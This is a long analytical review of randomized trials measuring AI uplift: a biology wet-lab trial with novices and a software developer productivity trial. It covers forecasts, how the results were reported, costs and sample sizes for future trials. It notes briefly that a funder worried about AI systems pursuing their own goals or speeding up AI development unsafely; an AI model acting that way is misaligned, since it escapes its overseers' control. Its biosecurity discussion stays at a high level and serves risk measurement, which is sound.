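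The trial showed that forecasters had overestimated how many beginners would succeed with AI, but it did not rule out their forecast that AI would roughly double the success rate. The forecast risk ratio of 2.25 is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

### Risk estimates before and after

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely people were to cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. An outbreak counted as major if it caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more.

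Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, six lowered their estimate and one raised it, and their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

METR wrote that the trial had caused "several people" to revise their risk estimates "somewhat downwards", which the survey supports. Parry and colleagues' own summary says that most forecasters revised their estimates down, but only 40% did.

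Of the 35 people who changed their estimates, 26 lowered them and nine raised them. If they had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.6% of the time. The trial is the most likely cause, although the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions. Seeing those predictions probably explains why their estimates moved closer together, but people moving towards the middle should have gone up about as often as down. The size of the fall is less certain, because Parry and colleagues give the original median for all 77 people as 0.3% in their text and 0.2% in a footnote, and that difference is as large as the change itself.

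The forecasters changed their minds much more about what novices can do in a laboratory than about the risk of an outbreak. This is reasonable, because an outbreak could also come from a laboratory accident or from trained people, and the trial studied neither.

The forecasters may have relied too heavily on the trial when predicting future success rates. Asked what would happen if Active Site repeated it with 2026 models, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI arm to succeed, and half of the forecasters answered between 6% and 7.5%. For a repeat in 2030, the median was 11%. But the trial's four successes among 77 people (5.2%) are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%, even before allowing for better models. Their close agreement probably comes more from starting at the same observed 5.2% than from good evidence about 2026.

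Parry and colleagues also asked how a different result would change the forecasters' views. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. An earlier survey gives some reason to doubt such answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 already matched such a team, yet the median starting estimate in the survey for the wet-lab trial was still 0.3%. This suggests that asking people to predict how they would react to a result is a poor substitute for surveying them again afterwards. However, the two surveys covered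 different groups and asked slightly different questions, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone ignored their own forecast.

### How far a null result should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that AI doubles a beginner's odds of completing the core tasks and that it makes no difference. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling, so if AI did double the odds, the trial would produce a null result 64% of the time. If AI made no difference, it would produce one about 95% of the time, because the test has a 5% risk of a false alarm. The reader started at odds of 1 to 1, so the new odds in favour of a doubling are

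1 × 0.64 ÷ 0.95 = 0.67,

which is a probability of 0.67/1.67, or 40%. The null result should therefore move this reader only from 50% to 40%. The same calculation gives the following results for other effects.

| Effect the reader has in mind | Power | Belief in the effect after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the odds of success | 36% | 40% |
| AI triples the odds of success | 73% | 22% |
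| The effect Active Site planned for, if its predicted success rates had been right | 90% | 10% |

A reader who knew only the planned power of 90% would become far too confident that AI doesn't help much.

The exact counts are more informative than the word "null", because the AI arm had slightly fewer successes than the control arm, which would be less likely if AI helped a lot. If the reader uses the exact split of the nine successes, their belief in a doubling falls to about 30%, and their belief in a tripling to about 14%. Each figure also assumes that the only alternative is no effect. Someone who thinks AI might increase success by a modest 40% should put more weight on that possibility, since it fits the data about as well as no effect does. Under all these assumptions, a large uplift becomes less likely but remains possible, so the forecasters who slightly lowered their risk estimates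 judged the evidence about right.

### What experts expected of the developers

For the developer trial, Becker and colleagues collected forecasts from 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts. They told both groups about the study's design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI tools. They offered most of the forecasters up to $50 for an accurate forecast, and about a third up to $100.

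The economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%. By those forecasts, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 61 or 62 minutes with it. In the trial, it took the equivalent of 119 minutes with AI. The developers had forecast a saving of 24%, which was closer to the result than either group's forecast, perhaps because they knew their own projects.

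This trial contradicts these forecasts more clearly than the wet-lab trial contradicted the forecasts made for it, because even the most favourable end of this trial's confidence interval is a 2% slowdown. The result applies only to experienced people working on code they knew well, but the experts knew that was the setting when they made their forecasts.

Forecasters overestimated AI's benefit in both trials. The overestimate may not be specific to AI, since Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate effects in social science generally.

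The experts' surprise is on record, but Becker and colleagues report no second round of forecasts that would show whether the experts changed their views. METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers offers some indirect evidence. Looking back, the median respondent thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when the developers in METR's study were doing many of their tasks. The respondents could be right, because they did different work and were rating its value rather than its speed. Still, if they had heard of the slowdown, it hadn't persuaded most of them that AI was no use to them at the time.

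METR's own staff, who gave the lowest estimates, may have learned from the trial to distrust their impressions. But METR also suggests that they may have overcorrected, or may have fewer chances to benefit from AI in their work. The survey compared groups at a single point in time, so it can't show that the trial changed the staff's minds.

### How the developer result travelled

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI's abilities and risks written for policymakers, cites the slowdown when discussing whether AI makes people more capable. It reports that AI slowed "experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks" and that they had believed it sped them up. It doesn't give the date of the work or the models used, or mention that the programmers had worked on the same projects for years, so a reader could easily take 19% as a general fact about AI and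 difficult programming. However, the review also cites studies in which developers finished certain tasks 20% to 30% faster, and it calls the overall evidence inconclusive.

A short description can include the important conditions. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, gives the year, the developers' experience and the maturity of the projects in one sentence, and presents the result alongside trials that found large gains.

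Some writers misreported the new estimates that METR published in February 2026. The blog post *METR's February 2026 Update* (2026), which METR did not write, said that developers were "still 19% slower" and that the headline finding hadn't changed. The 19% figure came from the 2025 trial. Both new estimates were of time savings, but they were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

*Vibe Coding*, a review from August 2026, makes a similar mistake. It describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged, when it had gone from 19% more time to 18% less. METR's wording may have contributed to the mistake, because its update refers to "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time. Someone who reads a negative speedup as a slowdown would conclude that the estimate had barely changed.

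*METR’s developer productivity research* criticised posts that made the opposite mistake by treating the 18% saving as a firm finding. Both errors come from picking one number out of an update whose main point was that its numbers were unreliable.

The correction also seems to have spread less widely than the original result. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* describes the first study as having been "all over the place", but reports finding the February update only some time after METR published it. This is one person's experience, though a clear and unexpected result may well attract more attention than a notice about problems with a study's design.

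### How the biology result travelled

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in the same month as the wet-lab trial, but too early to include it. It notes that the Frontier Model Forum had helped fund a study of novices that had not yet reported results. It also says that a "real-world uplift study" found substantial help with tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, citing Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4, in which people wrote plans but did no laboratory work. Policymakers who rely on the 2026 edition will therefore learn about the large uplift in planning but not about the null result in the laboratory. The report rightly says that larger studies are needed.

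*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, calls the laboratory evidence mixed and contrasts it with the gains novices made when answering biology questions on a screen. It concludes that AI may help much more with digital work than with physical work, and mentions the argument that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than people think. This summary is fair, since the trial's wide interval doesn't support the stronger claim that AI cannot help novices.

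Readers can also overestimate how much AI helped in the trial. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that AI "did improve" performance in cell culture. The AI arm finished sooner on average, but the difference in success rates among all participants was not statistically significant.

Companies still run written tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test in which a company gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either its new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The company found Beam slightly safer. The report warns that the test did not measure tacit knowledge, laboratory skill or troubleshooting, and could not show whether the plans would work. The wet-lab trial supports that warning, but critics had made the same point about RAND's and OpenAI's studies two years earlier, so the warning isn't evidence that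 the trial changed how companies test.

Neither Hong and colleagues nor METR identifies a law or company rule that has changed because of the trial. Hong and colleagues offer their estimates as evidence for policy discussions that had relied mainly on theory. METR thinks the null result suggests a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, but it still advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed.

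### Whether opinion moved back in 2026

METR's change of view is the clearest on record. About seven months after publishing its finding that AI slowed developers down, METR thought that AI was probably helping developers more than it had in early 2025. It relied mainly on what participants said, which is weaker evidence than the original trial. Waiting was unlikely to produce better evidence, because developers were increasingly reluctant to work without AI. Their reluctance was a reason to think that AI had improved, but it was also the main obstacle to measuring by how much.

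The technical workers in METR's survey also reported larger gains for March 2026 than for March 2025. But they gave both answers in the same sitting in 2026, so the survey doesn't show what they believed in 2025. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could check public work for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated how much more value they were producing.

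In biology, there are new arguments for expecting more uplift but no comparable measurement of opinion. Jia and colleagues wrote in October that press coverage of AI and biological misuse had revived the debate over whether AI can help untrained people, so the null result had not settled it. A week or so later, Rodriguez and colleagues reported that bad advice had held back many of the trial's participants and that 2026 models gave better advice. A forecaster who had lowered their estimate because AI seemed unable to help with lab work would have good reason to raise it again. But Parry and colleagues' second survey came before this reanalysis, so the survey can't show whether anyone did. Rodriguez and Jia work with SecureBio, which warned about these risks before the trial, so their articles are not evidence that sceptics have changed their minds.

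## What trials cost and which studies funders might pay for next

AI models have improved since the 2025 wet-lab trial, and the most direct way to measure how much they now help beginners in a laboratory is to run another trial. Funders have to decide whether that is worth the cost when there are cheaper ways to track what AI can do, especially benchmarks.

### The price of a trial and of a benchmark

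The wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to Luca Righetti, a METR researcher who helped run it. In an article for METR, he compares this with the cost of two biology benchmarks. The Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million. LAB-Bench, which tests research skills such as designing protocols and interpreting figures, cost $2.9 million.

The LAB-Bench figure seems to come from a $2,946,250 grant from Open Philanthropy to FutureHouse, a non-profit that wants to build semi-autonomous AI scientists. The grant record refers to "benchmarks" and doesn't name LAB-Bench, so some of the money may have paid for other tests.

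A benchmark's cost per year also depends on how long it stays useful. LAB-Bench came out in July 2024, and Open Philanthropy noted that a few months later one of Anthropic's models performed at human level or better in two of its five categories. *LABBench2* (Laurent, 2026) introduced a successor in February 2026. If the first version was useful for those 19 months, its $2.9 million comes to about $1.9 million a year, the price of one wet-lab trial a year. But researchers could run LAB-Bench on every model released in that time for little extra money, while the trial covered only the models available in one summer.

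Trials done entirely on a computer are far cheaper than either. Open Philanthropy paid $54,650 for Merali's series of productivity experiments. J-PAL, a research centre known for randomized trials of anti-poverty programmes, offered up to $200,000 for a full trial in its Winter 2026 call for studies of AI. The wet-lab trial's budget would fund nine trials at that maximum, but computer-based trials can't test whether a beginner can keep cells alive.

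### A trial every six months

The wet-lab trial needed four people's full attention for over a year, and Righetti found it harder to hire people who could run such a project well, especially the operations, than to pay for it. AI companies could pool contributions for future trials, or government AI institutes could run them.

If that is right, a large one-off grant may buy less than steady funding that keeps a team together. The evidence is one person's experience of one trial, and the article also advertises jobs at Active Site. But Active Site has since recruited for at least four laboratory projects in 2026, which supports the argument.

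The other obstacle is that trials are too slow to run before every model release. Companies released four leading models while the wet-lab trial was under way. Righetti proposes running trials separately from releases, about twice a year at first, with several models in each. Companies would still run benchmarks on every new model, and the trials would show how far to trust the scores.

Suppose three successive trials find risk ratios of 1, 1.5 and 3 for models with benchmark scores of 40%, 55% and 70%. A company whose next model scores 72% would then have some reason to expect a large uplift before anyone had tested it on people. The wet-lab trial provides only a first, imprecise data point, so at two trials a year it would take at least another year or two to learn whether benchmark scores predict uplift. Two trials a year would cost $3.8 million at the 2025 price.

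Under Righetti's plan, a company might release a model some months before a trial shows that it needs stronger safeguards. That may be tolerable when the company runs the model on its own computers and can add safeguards later. The plan doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, and Righetti excludes releases that a company can't reverse.

### Why Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks

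Open Philanthropy prioritized benchmarks in its 2025 call for better tests of AI capabilities, which closed that April. For new tests of dangerous abilities, it invited only benchmarks for AI agents. It listed Lab-MM, which measures how well AI helps novices with laboratory work, as useful earlier research, but noted that Lab-MM tests human uplift rather than what an agent can do.

This follows from the risks that most worried Open Philanthropy, which were AI systems that pursue their own goals, automate dangerous research or speed up AI development beyond what anyone can handle safely. A trial in which a person uses a chatbot is a poor test of an AI that acts without one, but it is the more direct test of whether a beginner could use a chatbot to cause harm.

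The call also invited some work on human studies, namely planning towards randomized trials with novices and standards for running uplift studies. Righetti, who worked at Open Philanthropy at the time, is among the colleagues thanked for discussions about the call, so the arguments for trials and for benchmarks come partly from the same people.

Models keep outgrowing benchmarks. Open Philanthropy's call cites FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best models scored under 2% when it was released, and OpenAI's o3 soon scored 25%. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted tasks that take world-class experts days, so that a high score would be strong evidence of danger. Harder tasks would help a benchmark stay useful for longer, but they wouldn't show whether a beginner could use a model's answers.

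### How many people a repeat would need

The formula that Active Site used to plan the original trial also gives the size of a repeat. For 80% power instead of 90%, 0.842 replaces 1.282, and the test is still one-sided at the 5% threshold. If AI doubled the control arm's 2025 success rate of 6.6% to 13.2%, the average of the two rates would be 9.9%, and the number of people needed in each arm would be

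n = [1.645 × √(2 × 0.099 × 0.901) + 0.842 × √(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868)]² ÷ 0.066² = 252.3,

which rounds up to 253.

If AI instead raised the rate by 15 percentage points, to 21.6%, the trial would need only 66 people per arm. The larger effect needs about a quarter as many people, mainly because the formula squares the difference between the arms. (Fisher's exact test, which the original trial used, needs about 10% to 20% more people in both cases.)

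A trial to detect a doubling would therefore need 506 people, which would cost $6.3 million at the original trial's average cost per participant. The actual cost would probably be lower, because a larger trial can reuse the same task designs and much of the same equipment. Active Site's *Research Protocol Technician*, a job posting for a 2026 study, lists pay for novices at $26.25 an hour before bonuses, or about $4,200 for eight weeks. If wages were the only cost that grew, 353 more participants would add $1.5 million and bring the total to $3.4 million, but materials and supervision would raise it further.

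A trial would need 132 people to detect a 15-point rise, so a repeat at the original size of 153 would be large enough. Righetti uses a 15-point rise as an example of a result that would now be easier to interpret, because the first trial established how well beginners do without AI.

An even smaller trial could detect the result that would probably change the most minds. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues said they would more than double their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak if 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The formula gives 39 people per arm for that difference. But if a trial that small found no difference, it would not rule out a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

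### Easier and graded outcomes

A funder can also learn more from the same number of people by measuring an outcome that more of them achieve. Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis suggested that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The table shows how many people a trial would need to detect an effect of that size on three of the outcomes from 2025.

| Outcome | Success without AI | Success with AI, if 1.42 times as likely | People per arm |
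|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 9.4% | About 1,180 |
| Molecular cloning, easier milestone | 24% | 34% | About 250 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 78% | About 50 |

The saving comes with weaker evidence about whether people could make a virus, because a person who can grow cells is still a long way from making one. Active Site describes the same trade-off. It could detect differences better on tasks and steps where about half of the participants succeeded, but those results were less direct evidence about completing the whole sequence.

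A graded outcome, such as the number of steps a participant completes, measures everyone's progress, including that of people who don't finish. Hong and colleagues recommend their step-by-step measures as a template for later trials, and in its call Open Philanthropy also preferred graded scores to pass or fail for benchmarks. But AI could raise the average score by helping many people with the first few steps and nobody with the last. To make this visible, researchers could register the graded score as the primary outcome and also report how many participants complete the whole sequence.

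Giving people more time is another way to raise the success rate. Hong and colleagues suggest longer trials, or larger pilots to estimate the rate before setting the sample size. If 16 weeks instead of eight raised the control arm's rate on all three tasks to 24%, a trial would need 49 people per arm to detect a doubling. Wages would be about $0.8 million, compared with $2.1 million for 506 people over eight weeks. Nobody knows whether the extra weeks would help that much, so there is good reason to pay for a pilot first.

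### Novices or experts

Some critics of the wet-lab trial think it studied the wrong people. They argue that trained biologists can get more out of a model than beginners can, so a better model should help biologists first. On this view, a company that waits to see uplift among novices will already have given more capable people a dangerous tool. The critics also note that people with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and that a senior US biodefence researcher was probably behind the anthrax letters of 2001.

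The main argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a biological attack if they could. That makes 300 people in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. If AI raised each expert's chance of success by 10 percentage points, the expected number of successful attacks would rise by 0.02. Raising everyone else's chance by less than 0.01 percentage points would have the same effect.

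No feasible trial could detect a rise that small, so a null result among novices can't rule one out. The calculation also assumes experts are no more likely than others to attempt an attack and would do no more damage if they succeeded. But experts may have access to laboratories and pathogens, and one expert attack could be far worse than several by beginners. The calculation also leaves out people with some training, such as biology graduates, who far outnumber people with doctorates and may be held back by only one or two gaps in their knowledge.

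Trials with novices are more practical because researchers know how to recruit and score them, as the wet-lab trial showed. Experts are scarcer and differ more from one another. Righetti gives the example of a trial to test whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons of mass destruction. Success at such novel research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and the trial would need stricter oversight.

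Differences among experts are the easiest of these problems to solve, because each expert can do one task with AI and one without it, much as METR's developers did. The number of people needed, compared with a trial that has two separate arms, is then

(1 − r) ÷ 2,

where r is the correlation between one expert's scores on the two tasks. If r is 0.6, the fraction is 0.2, so 20 experts can do the work of 100. The formula assumes that nothing learned on one task carries over to the other.

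Righetti wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now, which seems right given how wrong the first predictions about novices were. A pilot could begin with ordinary research tasks that have a clear result, such as assembling a harmless piece of DNA. It would not test the most dangerous uses, but it would measure how much AI speeds up trained people's lab work. The main published lab trials have tested only beginners.

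### Studies under way in 2026

Active Site has already returned to studying novices. Two of its postings, both titled *Research Protocol Technician*, cover the eight weeks from 26 June to 21 August 2026 and the period from 24 September to 20 November. Both describe participants who work on cell culture, DNA assembly and putting DNA into human cells, either with or without an AI for the whole period. *Active Site*, a page from the AI safety research training programme MATS, confirms a new novice uplift study in 2026 and lists chat logs, weekly notebook entries and surveys among the study's data.

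According to each posting, participants work alongside about 40 other people. The two rounds together have about 80 people if that figure covers a whole round, or about 160 if it covers only one of the two daily shifts. With arms of equal size and the control arm's success rate from 2025, the combined data would have roughly 26% power to detect a doubling of that rate with 80 people and 41% with 160. The study could still detect a very large uplift, or a smaller one on easier outcomes. The rounds also differ slightly, because the autumn round requires only "limited" experience instead of capping it at two weeks.

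Active Site has advertised two other projects for people with some training. *Synthetic Biology Associate* offers 16 weeks of assembling genes with AI, from March to July. It is open to students and graduates with at least three months' independent experience of standard DNA techniques. *Molecular Biology Associate* offers similar people $30 an hour and a $2,000 performance bonus to assemble DNA between August and December, using tools such as Claude Code. Both are for junior researchers, who are considerably less experienced than the experts in the critics' argument. Neither posting mentions anyone working without AI, so the projects may not measure uplift.

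MATS also describes a plan to turn participants' records into a computer simulation of the laboratory. An AI model would choose an experimental step, and the simulation would return a result based on what happened to people who had tried something similar. Researchers could test each new model on it within days, as they do with a benchmark, but they would first have to show that it predicts the results of trials it wasn't built from. Warnings would be most useful when a new model suggests an approach that no participant had tried, but the simulation would be least reliable in those cases.

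Outside biology, the AI Safety Fund is paying for two human studies in cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a Morgan State University study comparing people's performance with and without AI, and a combined benchmark and human uplift study by the company Nemesys Insights.

Coefficient Giving's closest known grant is older and less specific. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, a copy of the grant record, lists $10 million over three years from September 2025 for Canary, a RAND project that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The record doesn't mention human trials, though $10 million would pay for five trials the size of the 2025 one.

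A funder could also pay for things that every trial needs. The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed shared libraries of tasks, common rules for what control arms may use, and versions of models that don't change halfway through a study. If every laboratory trial used the same tasks and the same kind of control arm, researchers could combine small trials to detect effects that no single one could.
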